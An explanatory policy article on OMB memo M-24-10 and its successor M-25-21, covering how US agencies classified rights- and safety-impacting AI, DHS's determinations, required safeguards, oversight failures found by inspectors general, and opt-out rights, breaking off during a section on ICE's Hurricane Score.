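# The Minimum Risk Practices in OMB Memo M-24-10 and the December 2024 Deadline

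## Deciding which AI uses were covered

M-24-10 is a memo that the US Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued on March 28, 2024 to govern federal agencies' own use of artificial intelligence. OMB is the White House office that sets management rules for the executive branch. Agencies must follow its memos, though this one gave members of the public no new legal rights. In the memo, titled *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence*, OMB's director at the time, Shalanda Young (2024), gave agencies until December 1, 2024 to apply safeguards, called "minimum practices", to any AI with a significant effect on people's rights or safety. An agency that missed the deadline had to stop using the AI unless OMB granted an extension or the agency's Chief AI Officer granted a waiver. The rules applied to individual use cases, meaning specific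 purposes for which an agency uses AI, so agencies first had to decide which of their use cases the safeguards covered.

### Where the memo came from and whom it bound

Most of OMB's authority for the memo came from Congress. The AI in Government Act of 2020 required OMB to issue a memo to agency heads about their use of AI, and two years later the Advancing American AI Act required it to find ways to ensure appropriate use and protect privacy and government data. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 30, 2023, also required each agency to name a Chief AI Officer. OMB published a draft memo two days after the order and received 208 written comments by early December.

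One commenter doubted that OMB could lawfully order an agency to stop using noncompliant AI. OMB's published reply, *Guidance on Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use* (2024), cited the two statutes and OMB's older power to set binding policy for government information technology. OMB declined other commenters' requests to tie agencies' budgets to compliance, but agreed to move the deadline from August 1 to December 1, 2024.

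M-24-10 lasted a year, until President Trump's OMB director, Russell Vought, replaced it on April 3, 2025 with M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025). The new memo merged M-24-10's two categories of covered AI into one called "high-impact AI".

While it was in force, M-24-10 applied to nearly the whole executive branch, including the independent regulatory agencies, which Executive Order 14110 had left out of its definition of an agency. OMB encouraged the intelligence agencies to adopt the minimum practices but did not require them to. No part of the memo applied to AI inside a national security system (roughly, a computer system that serves intelligence, military command or weapons). OMB had little choice about these exclusions, because Biden had reserved national security systems for a separate memorandum and Congress had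 kept the intelligence agencies out of the Advancing American AI Act. Some commenters feared that an agency could escape the safeguards by labeling a policing or immigration system as a national security system. OMB answered that federal law limits the grounds for using that label.

The Defense Department got a narrower exemption. It did not have to list its AI uses individually in the public inventory that other agencies release each year. It still had to apply the minimum practices to covered uses outside national security systems. It also had to release yearly totals showing how many AI uses it had, how many affected rights or safety, and how far those complied.

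Young's draft memo had excluded only agencies' regulation of other people's AI from its scope. The final memo also excluded basic and applied research, unless the research aimed at an application for the agency itself. An agency could evaluate a vendor's product without applying the practices if it did so only to decide whether to buy the product and did not otherwise use it in its operations. The agency was also exempt when it ran an AI in controlled conditions to carry out the tests that the practices required. OMB warned agencies not to apply that last exclusion to AI running in real-world conditions.

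### Two definitions and two lists

Under M-24-10, AI is rights-impacting if an agency uses what the AI produces as "a principal basis" for deciding something about a particular person or entity, or for taking action toward them. The decision or action must also have a legal, material, binding or similarly significant effect on civil rights, civil liberties or privacy; equal opportunity, for instance in education, housing, credit or employment; or access to critical government resources or services, including the ability to apply for them.

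Safety-impacting AI is a wider category than rights-impacting AI in three ways. The decision need not concern anyone in particular, the potential for a significant effect is enough, and the AI's output may produce an action directly, with no decision in between. The category covers effects on human life and well-being (including mental health), the climate and environment, critical infrastructure, and strategic assets such as high-value property or classified information.

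OMB did not define "principal basis," and most of the later disputes concern its meaning. OMB wrote "a" principal basis rather than "the" principal basis, so one decision can have several. The phrase also only makes sense if someone other than the AI is deciding, because an output is a basis for a decision when a person relies on it to decide. Having a person make the final decision therefore does not by itself take a use outside the definition. OMB left agencies to determine how much weight that person must give the output.

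OMB attached two lists of purposes that it presumed to meet the definitions of safety-impacting and rights-impacting AI, so that agencies would not have to argue every case from scratch. The safety list includes running the safety-critical functions of dams, power grids and nuclear reactors, moving vehicles autonomously, detecting weapons, and choosing to summon first responders. The rights list includes identifying criminal suspects, assessing the risk posed by immigrants and travelers, screening job applicants, and detecting fraud in government services, and both lists include medical diagnosis.

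Neither list was exhaustive. A use on neither list was still covered if it met a definition, and agencies had to review every current or planned use against the definitions. OMB rejected some commenters' request for a closed list because federal missions are too varied and a tool's risk depends too much on where an agency uses it. Other commenters asked for graded tiers of risk like those in the European Union's AI Act, but OMB considered its own method more streamlined.

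The lists and the definitions used different thresholds. A use fell on a list if the AI would "control or significantly influence" the outcome of a listed activity, but it met a definition only if the AI's output was a principal basis for the decision. A use in which the output significantly influenced a decision without being a principal basis for it was therefore presumed to be covered but could be removed.

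### Removing a presumed use

The memo called such a removal a determination, and only the agency's Chief AI Officer could make one. The officer consulted other officials but could not delegate the decision. It had to be based on a documented risk assessment of the specific system and setting, not on a general argument about the type of technology. One assessment could cover a group of closely related systems if their risks were substantially identical.

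The officer had to report the determination to OMB within 30 days, with its scope, justification and supporting evidence. The officer also had to keep a central record and reassess the determination if the system or its setting changed significantly. By December 1, 2024, and every year after, the agency had to certify that each determination was still valid and publish a summary with the reasons, as far as law and government-wide policy allowed. An agency with no determinations or waivers in force had to say so publicly.

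The procedure required a fair amount of documentation but not OMB's consent. OMB learned of a determination after the agency's Chief AI Officer had made it. The memo also made that officer responsible for promoting AI within the agency and advocating its benefits. The procedure applied only to purposes listed in the memo. If an agency concluded that an unlisted use did not meet the definitions, it did not have to report that conclusion to OMB or publish a summary of it.

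### Homeland Security's 27 determinations

The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) had more presumed uses to review than most agencies, because the lists include law enforcement, travel and immigration. Its Chief AI Officer, Eric Hysen (2024), reported in *AI at DHS* on December 16 that the department had 158 active use cases. He found that 39 were covered, 29 of them already deployed, and excluded 27 others that fell within a presumed category. Senior AI officials in each part of the department made the first assessment with their lawyers and subject experts. The department's information, privacy and civil rights offices then reviewed it, and Hysen made the final decision.

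Hysen explained two of the removals at length. The first concerned the Autonomous Surveillance Towers that Customs and Border Protection (CBP) operates along the border. Monitoring people's physical location for law enforcement is one of the purposes presumed to affect rights, and the towers carry sensors that detect people, animals and vehicles. But the AI only judges whether an object is a human being or something of similar shape, and CBP agents then look at every image alert and decide whether to act. Hysen therefore concluded that the output was not a principal basis for any decision affecting rights. He said his conclusion would change if a model predicted whether the person belonged to a smuggling group, or if a system sent agents out automatically, without human review. Because of the public interest in the towers, he told CBP to meet the minimum practices anyway, by February 1, 2025.

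The second was a photo check for people applying online for a work permit. The AI tests whether the uploaded picture is good enough to print on the card. If it is not, the AI alerts the applicant, who may send another or leave it. The check resembled a presumed purpose, using biometrics to control access to immigration services. But according to Hysen, it has no effect on how officials decide the application, so it did not raise the same concern.

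Hysen did class a third tool as rights-impacting. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) uses a "Hurricane Score" to estimate the risk that someone released from detention under electronic monitoring will stop complying. The score does not recommend detention or deportation, and officers treat it as one input among many, but Hysen classed it as rights-impacting because it informed their decisions. So DHS did not hold that human judgment always takes a tool outside the definition. The distinction seems to depend on whether an officer can check the output directly. An agent can look at a picture to confirm that it shows a person, but cannot check a prediction about someone's behavior that way.

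The fullest public objection is *A Start for AI Transparency at DHS with Room to Grow*, a January 2025 article on the law and policy site Just Security. It argues that "a principal basis" need only be an important factor, and that in many cases DHS appeared to treat human review as enough to keep a tool from affecting rights. The towers exist to start a process that ends with agents finding, stopping and detaining people, and an agent's review of the image partway through does not change where that process leads. The article adds that people tend to defer to automated outputs, which makes their review a weaker safeguard than it seems. Its more basic objection is that OMB's test considers the AI's output apart from the operation around it, when nearly every use of AI in immigration enforcement affects rights.

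The objection hardly applies to the photo check, because only the applicant acts on the output. The towers are a closer call, and DHS's position is defensible. An alert may well be the reason an agent looks at a stretch of desert at all, but the agent bases the decision on the picture. If starting the process were enough, every motion sensor with a trained model inside would be covered, and OMB's wording is narrower than that.

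DHS's decisions about translation tools are harder to justify. Just Security describes a tool that ICE was developing for live conversation with people who do not speak English. DHS did not classify it as rights-impacting, seemingly in part because staff would not rely on it alone for material vital to someone's rights or benefits. Yet officers are likely to use it to explain rights and deadlines, and an officer who needs a translation cannot judge whether it is accurate. DHS did count a comparable app, CBP Translate, as a covered use, although Hysen described it as a tool for informal conversation only. The two tools may differ in ways that justify treating them differently, but their purposes alone do not explain the decision.

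A system could also fall outside the memo before any determination was made, if the agency did not consider it AI. ICE's Risk Classification Assessment recommends an outcome for certain detention decisions, which seems closer to the core of the definition of rights-impacting AI than a tower does. DHS did not consider it AI, so the memo did not apply. OMB's definition of AI set no minimum level of technical complexity, but it excluded software that follows only rules written by people.

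### The same test since 2025

Vought's M-25-21 kept the phrase "principal basis" but loosened the rules around it. M-24-10 presumed that a use for a listed purpose was covered once AI significantly influenced the outcome, while M-25-21 presumes a listed use to be high-impact only where AI serves as a principal basis for the decision. An "appropriate agency official" may now make the determination and notify the Chief AI Officer in writing, and OMB can see it on request. The Chief AI Officer can still overrule it at any time, and agencies must still publish summaries. Under M-25-21, a use can be high-impact with or without human oversight, but a footnote adds that AI may be part of a decision process in a listed category without being a principal basis for the result.

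The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which sets federal hiring policy, has since tried to explain what the phrase means. In *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process*, issued on August 27, 2026, OPM director Scott Kupor (2026) advised agencies that several common uses are generally not high-impact. These include drafting job announcements, checking files before a job offer, screening résumés and summarizing candidates. The last two are more surprising, because pre-employment screening is on the list of uses presumed to be high-impact. Kupor argues that when an official independently reviews the evidence, evaluates the reasoning and only then adopts the AI's work, the official's review supplies the justification for the decision. Human oversight "by itself" does not exempt a use. If officials in practice approve outputs without going back to the applicant's documents,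 or record a reason that merely restates the AI's, the agency must treat the use as high-impact. Even AI that scores and ranks candidates can fall outside the category if an official can trace each score to the adopted rating plan and the applicant's own answers.

This is a better account of "principal basis" than OMB or DHS gave in 2024, and it would sort the DHS cases fairly well, because the agent can check the tower's image but the officer cannot check the translation. Although OPM consulted OMB, the account is only advice, and agencies remain responsible for their own determinations. Kupor attached model wording for these, with blanks to fill in.

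OPM wants AI to speed up hiring, which takes 87 days on average according to OPM's *Hey Siri, Hire a Federal Employee*, against a target of 80. Kupor's conditions for screening require an official to consider the whole application and be able to reach the same result from the source documents. Doing so reduces the time saved, which gives officials an incentive to trust the summary instead. Under OPM's test, that would make the tool high-impact, but few outsiders could tell whether it had happened.

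OPM's chief information officer, Adam Starr, called agencies "overly cautious" for assuming that the high-impact standard covered any use of AI in hiring. FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026) reported that Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, welcomed the clearer instructions but objected to the result, because a tool can strongly influence who gets a job and still not be subject to the safeguards. Anex-Ries saw the same logic in several agencies' latest inventories, which often treated a tool as low-impact if it did not make the decision directly.

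The Small Business Administration was piloting a model to detect fraud in pandemic loans and had not listed it in its inventory. In an advisory released on September 28, 2026, and quoted in FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026), the agency's inspector general, its internal watchdog, judged the pilot to be high-impact. Managers had told the inspector general's staff that it was not, "even though the model would be potentially flagging loans as fraudulent."

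Both memos list detecting fraud against government services among the uses presumed to be covered. M-25-21 exempts some small pilots from the safeguards if the Chief AI Officer certifies them, but the managers' answer was about classification. An official who removes a presumed use from the category must document why it does not meet the definition. The inspector general found that the agency had no process for identifying high-impact uses and that its AI governance board had not met. The agency accepted all six of the inspector general's recommendations, including one to build such a process.

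## Safeguards required for every covered use

Once an agency had classified a use as covered, it had to apply nine minimum practices. Three came before use: an impact assessment, a test in realistic conditions and an independent evaluation. The other six continued for as long as the agency used the AI. For rights-impacting AI, agencies had to apply six additional practices, on matters such as bias testing and appeals. M-24-10 set the same deadline for existing systems as for new ones, so an agency that had used a tool for years still had to complete the assessment required for a new tool before launch. Agencies also had to document how they carried out each practice and be ready to report it to OMB.

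### Before use

The impact assessment began with the AI's purpose and expected benefit. The agency had to support the benefit with specific metrics it could check after deployment, such as reductions in cost, waiting time or risk to life. If it could not quantify the benefit, it could offer a qualitative analysis showing that AI suited the task better than the alternatives.

The agency then had to record whom the AI would affect most and work out how it could fail, both on its own and through the way people used it. The agency should not use the AI if the benefits did not "meaningfully outweigh" the risks, but OMB supplied no scale for comparing them.

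In the assessment, the agency also had to document where the data came from, whether it was good and representative enough for the purpose, and whether it was broad enough for the cases the AI would handle. Some commenters on the draft objected that nobody could exhaustively document training sets of hundreds of gigabytes, and that disclosure could expose trade secrets. OMB kept the requirement because flawed training data affects how a system performs later, but accepted detailed summaries. An agency that could not get the data after a reasonable effort had to obtain "sufficient descriptive information" from the vendor instead.

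Agencies had to test the AI under conditions as close as possible to real ones and show that it would work where they meant to use it. When a vendor withheld its code, model or data, the agency could send the AI queries and study the outputs, or give the vendor test data and ask for the results. The second option is weaker because the vendor sees the test data and runs the test itself. Young separately recommended checking that vendors do not train their systems on an agency's test data. If the results did not show that the AI would deliver its benefits and that the agency had sufficiently reduced the risks, the memo said the agency "should not" use it. OMB seems to have meant this as an instruction, since it told commenters that the memo directs agencies not to use AI whose benefits do not meaningfully outweigh its risks.

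Finally, a reviewer who had not been directly involved in developing the system had to examine the assessment and test results and confirm that the AI worked as intended and that its benefits outweighed its risks. The agency's Chief AI Officer, an agency AI oversight board or an existing agency testing office could do the review, and they did not have to run any tests themselves. OMB wanted agencies to build the review into an existing step such as the Authorization to Operate, a senior official's formal decision to allow an information system to go into service.

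### An invented fraud tool

Suppose an agency buys a tool to screen 100,000 benefit claims, of which 1,000 (1%) are fraudulent. (These figures are invented.) The tool correctly flags 900 of the fraudulent claims (90%) and wrongly flags 4,950 of the 99,000 honest ones (5%). Staff therefore receive 5,850 flagged claims, of which about 85% are honest.

The tool's overall accuracy hides this. The tool sorts 94,950 claims correctly, so the vendor could truthfully advertise 95% accuracy, but a tool that never flagged anyone would be 99% accurate.

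The impact assessment should therefore state the benefit in terms of flags. Staff would find about 59 frauds if they checked 5,850 claims at random, but they find 900 by checking the 5,850 that the tool flags. The tool is a good way to choose which files to open first, but a terrible way to choose whose payments to stop. The assessment should list honest claimants among the people most affected, and staff treating a flag as proof among the ways the system could fail. It should also include the labor of checking the flags, which is about 2,900 hours at half an hour per file.

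The test has to use claims in which fraud is as rare as it is in the agency's real caseload. On a test set that was half fraudulent, the same tool with the same error rates would be right about 95% of the time when it flagged a claim, but that figure would be a poor guide to its performance on the agency's own claims. The testers also need to investigate some claims that the tool did not flag, to learn what it missed. They will have to investigate many, because only about one in 940 of those claims is fraudulent.

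The evaluator should compare the two documents. If the agency promises reliable detection in the assessment but only 15% of flags are correct in the test, it has not made its case. The evaluator should then ask what happens to a flagged claim. If an investigator opens the file while payments continue, the benefits may well outweigh the risks. If the flag stops the payment, 4,950 honest people go unpaid so that the agency can catch 900 dishonest ones, and the evaluator should not approve the system.

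### While the AI is in use

OMB's draft tied monitoring to human review, but OMB separated them after reading the comments. Monitoring is mainly technical. The agency watches for a decline in the AI's performance, changes in its effect on rights and safety, and attacks designed to exploit AI. In the human review, officials check whether the setting, risks, benefits and the agency's needs have changed. They must conduct this review at least once a year and after any significant modification, and must test the AI again in real conditions. The review must also involve an internal authority that had no direct part in developing or operating the system.

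The fraud tool shows why an agency needs both. Suppose fraud falls by half, to 0.5% of claims. The tool still catches 90% of it and still wrongly flags 5% of honest claims, so an agency monitoring only those two rates would miss the change. But only about 8% of the flags are now correct, so the tool may no longer be worth using.

When an agency finds a new or greater risk, it must reduce that risk by updating the AI or changing the procedure around it. If the risk stays above an acceptable level, the agency must stop using the AI "as soon as is practicable". Agencies can decide how to retire an existing system without disrupting essential work.

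Operators need periodic training on the tool they use, including training on automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer without enough scrutiny. Operators of the fraud tool would benefit most from learning that most of its flags are wrong.

M-24-10 required each agency to identify the decisions in which its AI was not allowed to act without additional human oversight, intervention and accountability, but it did not require a person to approve every output. Where nobody could step in quickly enough, as with a safety mechanism that has to act at once, the agency needed a fail-safe to limit the harm.

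The agency gives public notice mainly through a plain-language entry in its inventory. If people deal directly with a service that relies on the AI, and the AI is likely to affect them, the agency must also tell them about the AI and point them to that entry, before the AI acts if feasible.

OMB specified what the impact assessment must contain but let agencies decide the form of most other records. The middle column below therefore lists what an auditor could reasonably ask to see.

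| Practice | Evidence of compliance | When not to use the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Impact assessment | A dated document with benefit metrics, risks and data sources | Should not, if benefits do not meaningfully outweigh risks |
| Real-world testing | Error rates on cases like the agency's own | Should not, if results do not show the benefits and sufficient control of risks |
| Independent evaluation | A signed review that names the reviewer and the documents reviewed | No separate rule |
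| Monitoring | Performance records over time, with thresholds for action | No separate rule |
| Human review | A review from the past year, with new test results | No separate rule |
| Mitigation | A log of new risks and the agency's response to each | Must stop, if the risk remains unacceptable |
| Training | Attendance records and materials specific to the tool | No separate rule |
| Human oversight | A list of decisions the AI may not make alone, and records of staff overruling it | Not for those decisions without a person, or a fail-safe where nobody can step in |
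| Public notice | A readable inventory entry and the notice that people actually see | No separate rule |

Even where the last column gives no separate rule, the general duty to stop using noncompliant AI after the deadline still applied.

### How the practices failed

Outsiders could look for this evidence only in the inventory, and CBP put almost none there in December 2024. According to Just Security, CBP gave the same statement about risks for every covered use without an extension. These uses made up a third of all the covered uses that DHS had deployed. For each, CBP stated that it had tested the system in operational or real-world environments, that "risks have been identified and mitigated", and that the details might be sensitive for law enforcement.

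OMB allowed agencies to withhold sensitive law enforcement information, and Just Security accepts that the inventory technically complied. But readers can't tell from the statement whether CBP tested a system thoroughly or barely at all. The statement was least convincing for CBP One, a phone app for people seeking asylum at the border, because DHS had published extensive details about the app's AI several months earlier.

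More detailed entries could also be uninformative. US Citizenship and Immigration Services listed specific risks for ARGOS, a tool that helps analysts look for fraud by companies, including its failure to recognize sarcasm. The agency cited "bias monitoring" as a remedy but did not state which bias it would monitor or what level would prompt action.

The later failures happened under M-25-21, which kept most of these practices for high-impact AI and set a deadline of April 3, 2026. DHS filled in most of the missing safeguard entries only in July, according to FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026). DHS also removed some entries. CBP reclassified a mobile identity tool for travelers as not high-impact without giving a reason, and erased the tool's published risk information. ICE moved a license plate reader back to pilot status and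 deleted its safeguard entries, all marked "in-progress". ICE also disclosed that a live translation service, apparently the one it had been developing in 2024, had been operating since June 2025.

*DHS's AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law* (Levinson-Waldman and Stafford, 2026), an October article for Just Security, concluded that DHS and ICE had not met even the Trump administration's minimal transparency standards. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Required Information in DHS AI Inventory; Oversight Questions Remain* (2026) reports that in February the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, had found the required information in the inventory. GAO checked whether DHS had supplied that information, while Levinson-Waldman and Stafford asked whether the public could judge a system's risks from it.

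In the entry for Mobile Fortify, ICE's facial recognition app, DHS answered a question about monitoring for harm to privacy and civil rights by saying that "sufficient monitoring protocols have been established", but gave no results or error rate. ICE also stated that it does not test or evaluate the matching models, which run on CBP's systems.

Even a good inventory entry gives little notice if nobody sees it. *AI Use by the US Government Is Ballooning* (2026), on security expert Bruce Schneier's blog Schneier on Security, criticizes the 2025 inventory for descriptions that were typically one sentence long. Few people would have come across them unless they followed FedScoop or a federal account on the code-sharing site GitHub.

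The Agriculture Department (USDA) did not have the minimum practices in place by the April 2026 deadline, according to the USDA Office of Inspector General's *Cybersecurity of Artificial Intelligence Technology at USDA* (2026). The inspectors picked eight AI uses whose descriptions suggested high impact and asked for the analysis behind their classification. The department's technology office had not performed or documented the reviews. Of the department's 82 operational AI uses, 73 had gone into service without an Authorization to Operate, the step in which OMB had suggested including the evaluation. Those 73 may still have been evaluated in some other way, and many were probably not high-impact.

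Monitoring was weak at the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA). FedScoop's *VA clinical staff rushed to use generative AI without oversight, watchdog finds* describes an inspector general's report on chat tools that staff used in clinical work. VA had no feedback loop for these tools and no way to detect patterns of error, although it had set up both for a pilot of note-taking software. It also could not identify which records staff had written with AI, so it could not check them for mistakes. The inspector general recommended that VA evaluate the chat tools as high-impact, so VA had probably failed to classify them correctly in the first place.

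Human oversight requires staff. Rudolf Rojas, a USDA technology program manager and security lead, said at an October 2026 event that keeping a person in the loop was "untenable" after cuts to staff and contract support (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*). Rojas was speaking of AI tasks in general, not of a covered use. He qualified this by saying that AI agents should have minimal privileges and work only within a sound risk management framework, on networks that the agency continuously monitors. Ajay Phogat, an adviser to CBP's chief information officer, spoke in favor of keeping people in the loop at the same event.

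Neither memo requires a person to be involved in every decision, so an agency could follow Rojas's approach for routine work and still comply. But monitoring a network will not reveal that a particular claimant is honest. An agency that adopted the hypothetical fraud tool and then lost the staff for those 2,900 hours of checking would have to stop using the tool or act on its flags without checking them.

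Even with enough staff, reviewers may defer to the AI, as Just Security warned. Froude (2026), in *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance*, argues that people cannot review an AI's output without being influenced by it. That is too strong as a general rule, since an investigator who has the claimant's bank records can overturn a flag.

### Is a reviewer inside the agency independent enough?

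For the evaluation before use, "independent" meant only that the reviewer had no direct part in developing the system. Mondaq's *White House Finalizes AI Risk Management Standards for Federal Agencies* pointed out that OMB did not require a reviewer from outside the agency. An office with testing duties could evaluate a tool it was about to operate, provided someone else had built it. This matters because agencies buy so much of their AI. Shah (2025), in *Five Findings from an Analysis*, found that DHS had built very little of its own, so most of its officials would count as independent reviewers of most of its tools.

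The best argument for internal review is that an AI tool's risks depend on where it is used. Some commenters wanted a central body to approve AI through FedRAMP, the government's security authorization program for cloud services. OMB refused because a tool that summarizes text needs very different testing for news articles than for veterans' benefit applications. Agency staff know the work and can see sensitive files that an outside firm might not be able to see.

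Some agencies assigned the review of AI to a standing team. The State Department set up an independent testing and evaluation group, according to Biometric Update's *Federal departments, agencies issue plans to implement OMB AI policy*. OPM (2024) planned for an AI Governance Board to review each product before production and every year afterward. Internal review can also find problems. Hysen's office discovered that ICE was not testing its Hurricane Score enough for bias; more testing followed, and ICE agreed to continue it.

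The argument against is mostly about incentives. A Chief AI Officer who evaluates a tool must also promote AI, and a board that has approved a project at each earlier stage, as OPM's would, has some stake in approving it again. Shah complains that DHS often certified its own compliance instead of using a third party, and that the civil rights office it relied on had no enforcement powers. At VA, the inspector general found that leaders' emphasis on removing barriers to innovation had influenced their decisions about oversight. In October 2026, *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy* (Wilkinson, 2026) reported that DHS's Chief AI Officer may now waive any requirement in the department's AI policy, even for prohibited uses. Any evaluator below that officer therefore has less power to block a tool.

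The record does not settle the matter, because the clearest failures did not involve an insider approving a bad tool. USDA had no reviews to show, and VA had not applied the safeguards. Inspectors general found both problems. They work within their agencies but also report to Congress, which makes them more independent than a Chief AI Officer. Nextgov's *DHS must do more to appropriately govern AI, watchdog finds* (2025) reported that in early 2025 DHS's inspector general praised the department's progress on AI but listed 20 areas for improvement. However, inspectors general usually publish their findings late. USDA's did so in May 2026, about an inventory from 2024.

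Internal review is probably good enough for something like the photo check for work permits, where a mistake means the applicant has to submit another photograph. It is too weak for enforcement and fraud tools that an agency's leaders badly want, unless outsiders can see what the reviewer found. OMB did not require agencies to publish the evaluation. Some commenters had asked it to make agencies release their AI documentation for public comment, but it declined because existing laws and policies limit what agencies may share. In FEDagent's *DOJ Expands AI Use for Law Enforcement*, Patrick Eddington of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, said it was extremely hard to tell from the Justice Department's 2025 inventory "who's conducting the oversight or auditing or stress testing."

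## Extra safeguards for AI that affects people's rights

M-24-10 added six practices for rights-impacting AI to the nine that applied to every covered use. Two concern discrimination, and the other four give people a say in how an agency uses the AI, notice of a decision against them, a chance to have a human reconsider it, and a way to opt out of the AI.

Much of this came from the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a nonbinding white paper that the White House science office published in 2022. In *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda*, Friedler and Selbst (2025) showed that the borrowing extends to specific phrases, such as the "fallback and escalation system" for people who contest a decision. Sorelle Friedler co-wrote the white paper and contributed to M-24-10.

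OMB made some of the six practices more binding than others. Other laws took precedence over most of them, which is normal for a memo of this kind. The qualifiers "where practicable" and "where appropriate" mattered more, because they let the agency decide whether it had to act at all.

### Discrimination

The rules on discrimination were the firmest. Before using the AI, an agency had to record in its impact assessment whether the data contained information about a class that federal law protects, such as race or age. Deleting that information does not rule out discrimination, because a model can often infer it from other data, such as a home address, which can serve as a proxy for race. OMB wrote that agencies "should" check for proxies, so the check was only a recommendation.

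The agency had to test, in real-world conditions, whether the AI performed significantly worse for some demographic groups than for others. The hypothetical fraud tool wrongly flags 5% of honest claims overall, but the rate could be 4% for four-fifths of honest claimants and 9% for the rest. The agency would not know unless it broke the results down by group. OMB did not say how large a gap had to be to count as significant.

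The agency then had to reduce any disparity that led to unlawful discrimination or harmful bias, or that made the government's treatment of people less equitable. The explicit duty to stop using the AI was narrower and applied only when the agency could not adequately reduce a risk of *unlawful* discrimination. A disparity that was harmful but legal did not trigger it. After launch, the agency had to keep monitoring for discrimination, which new data or a new setting can introduce, and safely shut the AI off if it could not fix the problem.

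### Consultation, notice and appeal

Agencies had to consult the communities affected by the AI, but had to seek comments from the wider public only "where appropriate". They could hold hearings, hand out feedback forms or watch people use the system. They also had to ask for views on the safeguards, including how people could opt out. M-24-10 did not require an agency investigating fraud to consult its suspects, but suggested talking to civil society groups or academics instead.

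When AI led to an adverse decision about a person, the agency had to tell that person, unless another law or government-wide policy prevented it. The notice had to include a way to contact the agency and information about any right to appeal. Agencies could delay the notice if sending it immediately would interfere with an active investigation. They also had to honor any existing right to an explanation, though OMB did not create a new one. OMB accepted that nobody may be able to explain exactly how a model reached its output, and asked agencies to describe the data, the AI's design and its role in the decision.

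Agencies had to offer human reconsideration only "where practicable", and a remedy "if appropriate". They could use an existing appeals process. An agency that could not offer an appeal still had to arrange another form of human oversight.

For the fraud tool, these duties depend on what happens when it flags a claim. If the flag only prompts an investigator to open the file, the agency has arguably not yet decided anything against the claimant and owes no notice. If the flag stops the payment, the agency has to notify every flagged claimant, most of them honest, and needs enough staff to hear their appeals.

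### The limits on opting out

The opt-out was the weakest of the six practices. Agencies had to let people choose a human alternative to the AI where practicable, and the option had to be prominent and easy to use. OMB considered the opt-out most important where people could reasonably expect an alternative, or where the lack of one would limit their access to a service.

Agencies did not have to offer an opt-out from AI used solely to prevent, detect or investigate fraud or cybersecurity incidents, or to conduct a criminal investigation, presumably because people committing fraud would opt out. If an agency also used a fraud tool's score to decide which claims to pay first, it could no longer rely on the exemption, because the tool would not be used solely for fraud. OMB added that other rules might still require an opt-out from some antifraud tools, such as those that use biometrics to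 verify identity.

A Chief AI Officer could also waive the opt-out by showing that the human alternative would be less fair, for instance because human reviewers treated a protected group worse than the AI did. The officer could also waive it if the alternative would cause the agency undue hardship. Undue hardship was a lower bar than the one for waiving other practices, which required a finding that the practice would increase risks overall or create an unacceptable impediment to critical operations. Every human alternative takes staff time, and OMB did not say how much of a burden counted as undue.

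### Face recognition at the airport

When the White House announced M-24-10, it used airport security as an example. DataGuidance's *USA* reports that travelers would be able to opt out of face recognition by the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), part of DHS, without being delayed or losing their place in line. A TSA camera photographs the traveler, and software compares the picture with the traveler's identification. An opt-out is practicable here because an officer can make the same comparison by eye.

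Travelers can still refuse a TSA face scan, and Miller (2026), in *You don't have to let TSA scan your face*, advised readers on November 29 that they could do so "almost certainly without any major repercussions".

Travelers may not know this. In a survey by the Algorithmic Justice League, an advocacy group, nearly three in four travelers said they had received no notice of the face scans, according to Biometric Update's *Report calls for halt to TSA's facial recognition experiment*. Some described verbal abuse or increased scrutiny when they tried to opt out. People who answer such a survey may have had worse experiences than most, but if anything close to that share of all travelers missed the notice, the opt-out was not prominent.

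There are practical reasons to want such a safeguard. In October 2026, *DHS Inspector General Finds That TSA is Not Properly Safeguarding Passenger Facial* (Cope and Ladun, 2026) reported that an audit had found a "significant weakness" in the technology's protection of passengers' privacy. The detailed findings are classified.

DHS had its own opt-out rule before M-24-10. Directive 026-11, issued in September 2023, gave US citizens the right to decline face recognition for certain uses outside law enforcement. It also prohibited DHS from taking enforcement action based solely on a match. In December 2024, tools that recognize or capture faces made up 14 of DHS's 29 deployed covered uses. Hysen reviewed their existing approvals under the directive to decide whether they complied with M-24-10. He considered the directive largely stricter than OMB's memo. However, the directive limited its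 opt-out to citizens, which OMB's memo did not.

Nobody outside DHS seems to know whether the directive is still in force. It was on the department's website on February 14, 2025, and disappeared shortly afterward, according to Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *DHS removes directive on face-recognition and face-capture technologies from website*. Illinois and Chicago allege in a lawsuit that DHS had rescinded it by February 14. Biometric Update's *ICE's expanding use of FRT on minors collides with DHS policy* reports that DHS could not confirm to the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a federal watchdog, that the directive was still official policy. The board's staff recommended that DHS restore the directive or issue a similar one.

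The directive required DHS's chief privacy officer to review TSA's facial recognition program, but PCLOB staff found that the officer had not done so, according to EPIC's *PCLOB Staff Report Recommends TSA's Facial Recognition Program Remain Voluntary* (2025). OMB's current memo does not require an opt-out for a system in regular use, so a traveler's ability to refuse facial recognition now appears to depend mostly on TSA's own policy.

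ICE does not let people refuse a scan by Mobile Fortify, its face recognition app for agents in the field, according to a DHS document described in 404 Media's *You Can't Refuse To Be Scanned by ICE's Facial Recognition App*. ICE keeps the photos for 15 years, including those of citizens. The app launched around June 2025, according to a lawsuit, after M-24-10 had ended. The memo might not have helped much even if it had still been in force. Its exemption for criminal investigations may not have applied, because immigration enforcement is largely civil, but ICE could have argued that letting people opt out of identification during a stop was impracticable.

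### The Hurricane Score

The best-documented test for discrimination under M-24-10 concerned ICE's Hurricane Score, an estimate of whether someone released under electronic monitoring will fail to comply. The model learned from patterns of absconding in earlier cases. Its inputs include how many violations the person has committed, how long they have been in the monitoring program and whether they have a travel document. A higher score leads to more intensive case management and, Just Security suggests, possibly more surveillance.

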